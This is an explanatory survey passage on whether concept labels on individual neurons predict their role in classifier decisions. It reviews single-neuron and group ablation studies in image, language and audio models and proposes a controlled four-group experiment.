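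The method builds a circuit step by step, grouping neurons only if they are related in meaning and one depends on the other. To measure dependence, Kwon and colleagues alter the earlier neuron and record how much the later neuron's activation changes. Because this is an intervention, if altering a "whisker" neuron halves the activation of a "cat face" neuron, the second depends on the first for that image.

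A neuron's circuit can therefore clarify its label. Of two neurons labelled "cat face", one may get its input from detectors of whiskers and ears and the other from detectors of fur texture. Both could have the same IoU, but painting over the whiskers should affect the first neuron more.

The dependence score measures an effect on another neuron, not on a class score. If the "cat face" neuron has no influence on "tabby cat", its link to the "whisker" neuron can be strong without contributing anything to the class along that path. CRP can also link layers, but it starts from the class score. In one example for "bee eater", a colourful bird, it traced the relevance of a neuron for animals on branches back to earlier neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Those links apply to the class decision, but they come from LRP's rule for dividing relevance, not from an intervention. To combine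 the two approaches, one would alter the neurons for wood or feathers and record both the later neuron's activation and the "bee eater" score.

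## Removing single neurons from image classifiers

In 2018, two groups of researchers removed neurons from image classifiers one at a time. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured performance over all classes together and found that neurons that respond mainly to one class are no more important than the rest. Zhou and colleagues looked at each class separately and found that such neurons can be crucial for particular classes, which is compatible with the first finding. They also compared removal effects with IoU, so their study tests whether a concept label indicates what a neuron does for a class decision.

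### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation map into one number per image and computed the mean of these numbers for every class. With μₘₐₓ for the highest class mean and μᵣₑₛₜ for the mean over all other classes,

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

The selectivity index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron with a mean activation of 3 for its top class and 1 for the others has a selectivity of 0.5. When there are many classes, a neuron can score near 1 even if it responds to several of them. For example, a neuron that responds equally to four classes and not at all to the others scores 0.50 if there are ten classes, but 0.98 if there are 365.

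They then set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much the test loss changed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to change the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons also did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that carry information about several classes.

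In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarised this as "cat neurons" being no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference. The post treats selective neurons and interpretable neurons as the same thing, but the original paper cautions that the experiments didn't measure selectivity for features, so the result may not extend to neurons that respond to a particular feature. Concept labels describe neurons of that kind, such as a bed detector, which may respond to several classes of room.

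Another weakness of the index is that a few strong responses can produce a high value, because it compares means. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on about 5,200 AlexNet neurons in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten of a class's 100 images and 0 on the other 90, so its mean for the class is 1, and its mean on all other classes is 0.1. Its selectivity is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82, although it misses 90% of the class. Gale and colleagues also examined neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors. These missed many images of the relevant class and fired on many images of other classes. Some of these errors are expected, since a bed detector should also fire on hotel rooms. But they do show that calling a neuron a "detector" because it passes the IoU cut-off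 overstates how well it detects the object.

### The same removals, class by class

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on the image collections ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places (365 scene classes). After removing each neuron, they measured the loss of accuracy overall and for every class, using 50 test images per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". The 0.2-point average drop equals about 73 points summed over 365 classes, so these two classes account for roughly half of it. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for "waterfall" and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half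 of the neurons in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. No single removal in the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

These results explain how the two studies can both be right. A large loss in one of 365 classes barely lowers overall accuracy. If selective neurons tend to matter a lot to a few classes, while unselective ones matter a little to many, then removing a selective neuron will tend to lower overall accuracy less but lower accuracy on the most affected classes more.

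The largest class loss is a noisy measure, though, because it is the worst of hundreds of results. Suppose removing a neuron corrects the classifier's answer on 2.5% of images and makes it wrong on another 2.5%. With 200 images in each of 365 classes, the worst-affected class would still lose between four and five points by chance. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, it would lose about ten. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller losses, but not losses of 23 or 50 points.

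More recent work has found similar effects in other networks. According to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, removing a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes lowered accuracy mostly for feline classes, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 showed a similar pattern. The "cats' eyes" label doesn't come from IoU. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, removing neurons specific to certain classes affected classification more than removing random neurons. However, removing 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" improved accuracy for "country" and "pop".

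### Does IoU predict the damage?

Zhou and colleagues correlated the effect of removing each neuron from the Places AlexNet with four properties of the neuron: its highest IoU with any concept, its class selectivity, its class correlation, and its L1 norm. Class correlation measures how closely a neuron's activation follows the probability that the network gives to a class. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights.

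The plots show accuracy losses as negative numbers, so a negative correlation between IoU and the change in class accuracy means that removing neurons with a higher IoU tends to cause a larger loss. The table gives the results in terms of the size of the loss.

| Neurons with a higher value of | Overall loss when removed | Largest class loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept IoU | Smaller | Larger, but a weaker relationship |
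| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger, a strong relationship |
| Class correlation | Smaller | Larger, a strong relationship |
| L1 norm of the weights | Larger | Larger |

A neuron that matches a concept well therefore tends to matter more to some class but less to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the relationship is weaker for IoU because neurons aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes; beds, for example, appear in many kinds of room. The comparison is also uneven, because selectivity uses each image's class and class correlation uses the network's own output. IoU uses neither, so it is notable that it predicts the largest class loss at all.

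Part of the correlation may come from differences between layers, since the analysis pooled all the neurons in the network. Later layers contain more neurons that match concepts. If removing a later neuron also tends to harm fewer classes but harm them more severely, IoU and class loss would be correlated even if they were unrelated within each layer.

Only the L1 norm was associated with a larger loss on both measures. But in the experiments on individual weights described earlier, most of the largest weights were not among the most critical. Chen and colleagues also removed groups of weights and retrained the rest. Removing the largest tenth left accuracy 10–20% below the baseline, but the damage that retraining couldn't repair came from removing weights in a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

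In a second experiment, which avoided the problem of pooling layers, Zhou and colleagues tested whether IoU can predict which class a neuron matters to most. They trained five copies of the Places AlexNet from different random starting points and used only the last convolutional layer.

1. For each neuron, they found the class that lost the most accuracy when they removed it. This was the correct answer.
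2. They described the neuron by its IoU with every one of 1,198 concepts, not just by its best match.
3. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the neurons of three networks to predict the correct answer from the IoU scores.
4. They tested it on the neurons of the other two networks, then repeated the procedure with selectivity and class correlation.

| Information about the neuron | Correct class predicted |
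|---|---|
| IoU with each concept | 38.67% |
| Correlation with each class | 38.28% |
| Selectivity for each class | 38.08% |
| All three predictions averaged | 39.06% |

Guessing at random among 365 classes would succeed 0.27% of the time. Always guessing the class that most often suffers the largest loss would do better, but Zhou and colleagues don't report that baseline. The three measures did about equally well. Zhou and colleagues state that IoU outperforms the other two, but the test covered only 512 neurons, 256 from each network, so the differences amount to two or three neurons.

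This is the best evidence in the study that a neuron's concepts are related to its role in class decisions. IoU scores contain no information about classes, yet they predicted the most affected class as well as measures that do. However, the predictor had to learn the links between concepts and classes, such as that a bed detector tends to matter for youth hostels, from removal tests on three similar networks. A researcher with only a list of labels would have to guess these links. The predictor also named the wrong class for about 61% of the neurons, although some errors may have been near misses, such as "bedroom" for "youth hostel". It also doesn't predict how large the effect is, and even a neuron that hardly affects the network has a most affected class.

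### Rotated directions and dropout

Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing any part of a layer would greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. They applied a random rotation to the layer, set one of the resulting mixtures of neurons to zero and reversed the rotation. The rotation loses no information, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing the mixture.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet-18, removing a single neuron generally reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture of neurons did. It also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but Zhou and colleagues had to magnify that plot 1,000 times to make the difference visible. A mixture contains a little of many neurons, so removing it spreads the accuracy loss over many classes.

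This control also helps with noise, because the largest loss for a random mixture, like the largest loss for a single neuron, is the worst of hundreds of results. Chance alone therefore can't easily explain why removing neurons does more damage. The control shows that individual neurons have specialised roles. It is weaker evidence about concept labels, because it doesn't compare neurons that match a concept with neurons in the same layer that don't.

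Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its neurons at each training step. This lowered accuracy by 2% and greatly reduced the largest class loss from removing a neuron in that layer. Network Dissection could also label far fewer neurons. In the layer before it, the largest class losses increased, apparently in compensation. Training with batch normalisation reduced the class losses across all layers and left accuracy about the same.

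The fall in both labels and class losses is consistent with a link between them, but dropout could cause each fall separately. A network that has to classify images with half of a layer's neurons missing learns to tolerate their removal, whether or not those neurons match concepts. Batch normalisation may also explain some of the disagreement between the 2018 studies, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, while Zhou and colleagues used a standard AlexNet without it.

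### Low cut-offs and modest losses

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) argues that the evidence for concepts in single neurons is weak. He proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection addresses only the first condition.

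Freiesleben considers the evidence on the first condition unimpressive. The best examples in the original Network Dissection study have an IoU of about 0.3, and the cut-off for labelling a neuron, 0.04, is surprisingly low. Even in ResNet, which had the most labelled neurons, only a small fraction of the neurons passed the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. As many as 37 neurons matched "airplane".

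The objection to the cut-off is fair when a study counts detectors, but it doesn't apply to the main results of Zhou and colleagues, who used the IoU values directly. A low IoU can partly reflect the small area on which a neuron counts as firing, but a neuron with an IoU of 0.05 may still respond mostly to something other than its labelled concept.

On the second condition, Freiesleben points out that removing a neuron lowered class performance by about 8% on average, and that the 50-point loss for "waterfall" was an extreme case. Some of that 8% may be noise of the kind described above. But each test removed only one of the hundreds of neurons in a layer, so even a loss of several points in one class could mean that the neuron contributes substantially. The bed neuron comes close to meeting both conditions, since it fires on beds and removing it harms the recognition of rooms with beds.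 But the network still recognised many of those rooms without it, so it can't be the only part that represents beds or the only evidence the network uses.

Freiesleben suggests that removing all 37 airplane neurons would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. He didn't test this, and it doesn't follow from small individual effects, because redundant neurons can make up for the loss of one but not of all. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five neurons most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing a random set of neurons made almost no difference. These results cast doubt on Freiesleben's guess but don't refute it, because Zhou and colleagues used a different network and chose neurons by the damage their removal caused, not by their labels.

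Freiesleben criticizes researchers more broadly for relying too much on striking images and too little on testable hypotheses. He draws on *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, in which Morcos and Leavitt make the same criticism of both heatmaps and single-neuron methods. If a label and a heatmap both seem right because they match what a person expects to see, their agreement may reflect that expectation more than how the network works.

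### Training networks to have little selectivity

Removing a neuron from a finished network shows whether that network uses it, but not whether the network needed to develop such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, studied this second question by controlling selectivity during training. They changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

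Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They applied this to every layer before the output layer and trained 20 networks for each setting.

| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| α = −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with ordinary training |

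A neuron with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. At 0.12, the ratio is about 1.3. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy much more. With α = 5, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

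A network penalised for having selective neurons could move class information from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures. The selectivity of these mixtures also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks hadn't simply shifted selectivity from neurons to mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, and highly selective mixtures remained even though individual neurons had become less selective. This exception matters for comparing the study with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found their clearest class-specific effects in a last convolutional layer.

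The experiment is strong evidence that an accurate classifier doesn't need highly selective neurons, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier doesn't use the selective neurons it has. A network trained with the penalty might recognise bedrooms well without a bed neuron, while the Places AlexNet loses 15 points on "bedroom" when its bed neuron is removed. Leavitt and Morcos also controlled selectivity for classes, not IoU with concepts, so their networks could in principle still contain good detectors of objects that many classes share.

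Later work suggests that the role of selective neurons depends on their layer and on the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed neurons from ResNet-50 in order of selectivity, starting with the highest, and compared the results with removal in random order. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage to overall accuracy than random removal in the early and middle parts of the trained network, but more damage in the last part.

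Selectivity rose sharply at the start of training, then fell in the network's early and middle layers but stayed high in the final layers. Ranadive and colleagues found that the network performed significantly worse when they penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, but almost as well as an ordinary network when they waited until after the first pass through the training images. They conclude that many selective neurons in those layers are remnants of early training, when the network relied on them more. A neuron in the middle of a finished classifier may therefore respond clearly to one class because it was once useful for recognising that class, even if the network now depends on it very little.

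## Removing and keeping groups of neurons

Removing one neuron at a time can't show how much a class decision depends on several neurons together. Bau and colleagues removed groups of neurons from their VGG-16 scene classifier, and also tried keeping one small group while removing the rest of the layer. Both tests suggest that each class decision depends mainly on a few neurons. The most important ones for "ski resort" have labels that fit a ski resort.

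### The ski-resort experiment

The experiment used the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ski resorts that the network labels as ski resorts and the share of other scenes that it labels as something else. A network that never outputs "ski resort" scores 50%, the same as guessing.

1. Remove each neuron alone and record how much balanced accuracy for "ski resort" falls on the training images.
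2. Rank the neurons by this loss.
3. Remove or keep whole groups from the ranking, and measure accuracy on separate validation images.

The four neurons at the top of the ranking detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons left in the layer | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
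| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network is 31.4 points above chance. Removing four neurons, less than 1% of the layer, takes away 17.4 of those points, and removing 20 takes away 27.9. Keeping only those 20 preserves 27.7. Other classes follow the same pattern. When Bau and colleagues removed each class's own top 20 neurons, balanced accuracy fell to 53.0% on average over the 365 classes. Keeping only the top 20 instead lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

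These averages matter more than the ski-resort figures because the validation set has only 100 images per class. A single ski-resort photograph counts for half a point, so the 3.7 points lost by keeping only 20 neurons amount to about seven photographs. However, noise of that size can't explain a fall of 17 or 28 points.

Removing the top 20 neurons lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 percentage points, so it didn't break the network in general. But it affected more than ski resorts. Summed over the 365 classes, the drop is about 255 points, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them. The rest probably came from other scenes with snow or mountains.

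With only the 20 neurons left, the network is nearly useless as a scene classifier, so the 77.7% needs careful interpretation. A network that recognised 90% of ski resorts but also answered "ski resort" for 35% of other scenes would score 77.5%. The 20 neurons clearly carry most of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but the score doesn't show whether the reduced network makes the same mistakes as the original.

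### Importance came first and the labels came afterwards

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 neurons by the effect of removing them, not by IoU or an attribution method, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the most important neurons for "ski resort" have plausible labels. It doesn't show that a neuron labelled "snow" is likely to be important, because the layer may contain other snow detectors that rank much lower. Nor does it show that an attribution method such as integrated gradients would have chosen the same 20.

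They did choose neurons by label in another network, which generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 neurons with the highest IoU for "tree" in one layer, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed intact. The label predicted what the neurons do in this case, but the generator's output contains the labelled concept itself. A classifier outputs a class such as "ski resort", and the label "snow" doesn't show whether a neuron contributes to that class.

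Labels and importance are also linked more generally in the scene classifier. Bau and colleagues listed the four most important neurons for every class, which gives 1,460 places for 512 neurons, an average of about 2.9 each. Neurons that appeared on many classes' lists had a higher IoU with their best concept than neurons that appeared on one list or none. This makes sense because a tree detector, for example, is useful for recognising parks, forests and ski resorts.

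This result seems to conflict with the AlexNet result of Zhou and colleagues, in which removing neurons with a higher IoU reduced overall accuracy less, but the two studies measure different things. A neuron whose removal lowers accuracy by one point in each of ten classes can appear on ten lists, while a neuron whose removal lowers it by 50 points in one class appears on only one list but reduces overall accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues also pooled neurons from all layers. Part of the link in VGG-16 could arise because a neuron that rarely fires will probably match no concept and matter to no class.

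### What necessity and sufficiency tests establish

A group of neurons is necessary for a decision if the network can't make the decision without it, and sufficient if the network can still make the decision when the rest of the layer is removed. The top 20 neurons come close to meeting both conditions for "ski resort".

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, turned these ideas into numerical criteria. They searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, and compared the model's predictions for the next word before and after an intervention. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With p for the intact model's probabilities, a group had to pass three tests:

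necessity: D(p, p without the group) ≥ 0.7

sufficiency: D(p, p with only the group left in its layers) ≤ 0.2

layer necessity: D(p, p with those layers emptied) ≥ 0.7

The last two tests leave in place a few neurons that are important for a large share of all inputs. The third test is included because information in a language model can bypass these neurons. If emptying the layers changes nothing, any group of neurons in them will pass the sufficiency test, even an empty group. VGG-16 doesn't have this problem, because everything that reaches the class scores must pass through the last convolutional layer.

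As with single neurons, neither test confirms a label. Both would give the same results if the "snow" neuron actually responded to any large bright surface.

Removing 20 neurons sets 4% of the layer to zero, and the stable accuracy on other classes suggests that the later layers still work well. The sufficiency test carries a greater risk of putting the network in an unnatural state, because keeping only 20 neurons sets 96% of the layer to zero. For example, a neuron in the next layer might receive +3 from the snow neuron and −4 from a sky neuron. On a photograph with both snow and sky, the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the test removes the sky neuron, the later neuron outputs 3. If that neuron supports "ski resort", the reduced network can reach the right answer by a route that the intact network doesn't use for this photograph.

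Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. They studied methods that look for a small part of a network that gives the same output as the whole. To expose the weakness, they wrote a deliberately bad method that removes active neurons that contribute little at each step, but never removes a silent neuron. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent on the same image in the intact network and had switched on only because others were missing. For an existing method with its original starting values, the figure was about 8%.

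They recommend choosing neurons by their contribution in the intact network, since a silent neuron then gets a score of zero. In the ski-resort experiment, the fully connected layers after the 20 neurons were exposed to this effect, but the neurons themselves were not, because the earlier layers that feed them were unchanged.

### Neurons that contribute but can be replaced

Suppose two snow neurons each add 2 points to "ski resort", nothing else supports that class, and its strongest rival has 1 point. "Ski resort" still wins by 2 to 1 if either neuron is removed, but loses by 1 to 0 if both are. Each neuron supplies half of the score and is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

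The class score can hide a neuron's contribution in the same way. If a later stage caps the combined score of two neurons at 2, removing either one alone leaves the score at 2. Gradient times activation is zero for both, as in the earlier example with a cap. Integrated gradients still assign 1 to each neuron, which is a fair account of their shared contribution.

Any ranking based on removing neurons one at a time, including the one for "ski resort", would place two perfect duplicates near the bottom, because each makes up for the loss of the other. This probably has little effect on the "ski resort" ranking, because the network is close to chance without the top 20 neurons, so the other 492 can't recognize the class on their own. Any second group in this layer that is sufficient would therefore probably have to include some of the top 20.

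Shilov and colleagues found a clear case of redundancy in a group of six neurons, each in a different layer, that makes Llama predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median divergence of 4.99 over 8,000 prompts, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four of the generally important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still removed.

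| Neurons kept from the group | Mean divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produced most of the group's effect, but removing it while keeping the other five neurons changed little. The pair in layers 5 and 12 did at least as well as the pair in layers 2 and 14, though the two pairs share no neurons. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting and point out that a group can be necessary even if none of its members is.

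In another group, however, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The result for a group doesn't show whether it contains many interchangeable neurons or one that matters and several that don't.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues found that two attribution methods, LRP and integrated gradients, could each pick neurons whose removal made language models refuse harmful requests. The two selections shared few neurons, with a Jaccard index of 3–6%.

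Redundancy therefore makes low neuron overlap ambiguous. If the neurons labelled "snow" and the neurons with the highest attribution scores for "ski resort" are mostly different, one group may be irrelevant to the decision, or each group may contain enough of the evidence to support the decision by itself.

### Class-specific neurons in audio models

Audio models provide some of the best recent comparisons between chosen and random groups of neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* selects the neurons that fire for only a few classes of sound, out of 36,864 in the model, and sets them to zero. In a test on emotional speech, removing 22 neurons shared by "anger" and "happiness" lowered accuracy for both, while accuracy for the other emotions changed little. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

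The music test mentioned earlier, in which accuracy rose for "country" and "pop", is an exception. The study reports no loss for "classical" and "jazz", which share the removed neurons and which the intact model had recognised perfectly. Removing 26 random neurons had no effect, so the chosen neurons do affect the output, but their label doesn't predict what that effect will be.

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) measured such effects in three larger models that answer questions about speech. They compared four ways of choosing neurons for an emotion, all based on how often a neuron fires, and removed 0.5% of the neurons each time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the emotion the neurons were chosen for and then for the other emotions. Random neurons were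 not chosen for any emotion, so they have only one figure.

| Neurons chosen by | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| How often they fire for the emotion | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| How few emotions they fire for (entropy) | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Difference from their average over all emotions | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
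| Lead of the top emotion over the second | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

The last two methods worked well. Removing an emotion's neurons lowered performance on that emotion by 12 to 15 points and barely affected the others. These methods don't use the model's output to score neurons, except that they only use recordings the model classified correctly. Information about firing can evidently be enough to find neurons that matter for a particular class.

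The second row shows why a random group isn't a sufficient control. In Audio Flamingo 3, removing the neurons that fire most often for an emotion did far more damage than removing random ones, which would have looked like a success if random neurons were the only comparison. But the removal damaged every emotion equally, probably because these neurons fire for nearly all speech. Choosing neurons by entropy, the main criterion in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, had a specific effect in only one of the three models, and that effect was modest.

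A later study with stricter controls got more mixed results. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked audio models whether a speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They chose 24 groups of neurons that fired more often for one of the two answers and compared each with 20 random groups that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Only seven of the 24 shifted the model's answers significantly more than the random groups did. In Kimi-Audio, though, removing one group turned 88% of the correct "healthy" answers into "impaired", compared with 16% for random groups.

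The researchers also compared the eight strongest groups with control groups whose neurons were similarly active, and six of the eight still had a larger effect than their controls. So activity doesn't explain most of the strong results, though it may explain some.

They also trained a simple classifier to diagnose speakers from the activations of the chosen neurons, and it did better than the models' own answers. A classifier trained on random neurons did about as well. Information about the diagnosis was spread across the network, although only a few groups of neurons controlled the answer. This matters for concept labels because many neurons' activations can correlate with a concept even when the model's decision depends on only a few of those neurons.

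### A test with four groups

None of these experiments compares neurons chosen by concept label with neurons chosen by attribution score. A direct test would divide the neurons in one layer of the scene classifier into four groups: those chosen by both methods, by label only, by attribution only, and by neither.

1. Divide the images into three separate sets. Use the first to compute each neuron's IoU with "snow", the second to compute its attribution score for "ski resort", and the third for all the removals.
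2. Take the 64 neurons with the highest IoU and the 64 with the highest positive attribution scores. If the two lists were unrelated, a layer of 512 would have about 8 neurons on both, 56 on each list alone and 392 on neither.
3. Draw groups of equal size, such as 8, from each of the four categories, and repeat the draw many times wherever there are more than 8 neurons to choose from.
4. Remove each group and record the score for "ski resort", its lead over the strongest other class, and accuracy for all classes. Repeat with the neurons' average activations in place of zero.

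The separate image sets prevent a quirk of one collection from putting the same neurons on both lists. If snow appears only in the ski-resort photographs of a small collection, for example, the two methods will agree more than they should. Testing on a third set prevents neurons selected by chance from appearing effective. Bau and colleagues similarly ranked neurons on training images and tested them on others.

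The groups need to match in activity as well as size. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of neurons from AlexNet and three other convolutional classifiers. They sorted each layer's neurons into 16 equal groups by selectivity for a class and overall activity. Removing the group highest on both measures did the most damage to recognition of the class, usually far more than removing neighbouring groups in AlexNet and VGG16. Removing selective neurons with low activity had little effect. If the neurons on both the concept-label and attribution lists happened to be the most active, removing them could do the most harm for that reason alone.

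The groups should also match on attribution score. Suppose the neurons on both lists have an average score of 3, and those only on the attribution list have an average of 2. We would then expect a larger loss for the first group from the attribution scores alone, so that loss wouldn't show that the label adds anything. Finding out what the label adds requires comparing neurons with the same attribution score and different IoUs.

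The following losses in the "ski resort" score are invented, but they show how the results could differ.

| Both | Label only | Attribution only | Neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 | Attribution finds the important neurons, and the label adds nothing |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Agreement identifies more important neurons than attribution alone |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 1 | The label finds important neurons that attribution misses |
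| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Neither method identifies the neurons that matter |

The first result is almost guaranteed in a network like ResNet-50 if the test uses the last convolutional layer, because a neuron's attribution score there practically equals the effect of removing it. The test is more informative in earlier layers, or in VGG-16, whose three fully connected layers make the result harder to predict.

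Redundancy can distort a comparison between groups of equal size. If the experimenter removes 8 of the 56 neurons on the label list alone, the other 48 can make up for them. Removing all 8 neurons that are on both lists leaves none in that category to compensate. The experiment should therefore also remove each category completely, with random groups of the same size as controls, and plot the loss as the groups grow. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports curves of this kind for emotion recognition. Accuracy fell first on the target task and later on control tasks, while removing random groups lowered accuracy only when the groups were much larger.

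The second half of the experiment changes the photograph, because removing neurons would not test whether the label "snow" is correct. An editor replaces the snow with bare grass and leaves the chairlifts, trees and people as they were. Suppose the "ski resort" score drops from 10 to 6, so the snow accounted for 4 points. The experimenter then returns to the original photograph but gives one group of neurons the activations it had on the edited one. If the score drops from 10 to 7, changing this group alone reproduces 3 points of the 4-point drop. This also avoids most of the problem with setting activations to zero, since each activation comes from a realistic image, though the combination of activations may still be unusual.

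This step could separate neurons that look the same in a removal test. A chairlift detector might have a high attribution score, and removing it might lower the class score as much as removing the snow detector. But replacing the snow would hardly change the chairlift detector's activation, so copying that activation into the network's run on the original photograph would leave the class score near 10. An equally large edit elsewhere, such as repainting a patch of sky, would show how much of the effect comes from editing itself.

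Bau and colleagues also used an adversarial attack, a change to the pixels too small to see that alters the network's answer. The attack changed the answer for one photograph from "ski resort" to "bedroom", although the snow was still plainly visible. The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and neurons for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were none. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those most important to the original and new classes. In these cases the decision followed the neurons' activations rather than the visible objects. The attack altered many neurons at once, but restoring only the snow neuron's original activation on the attacked photograph would show how much of the change depended on it.
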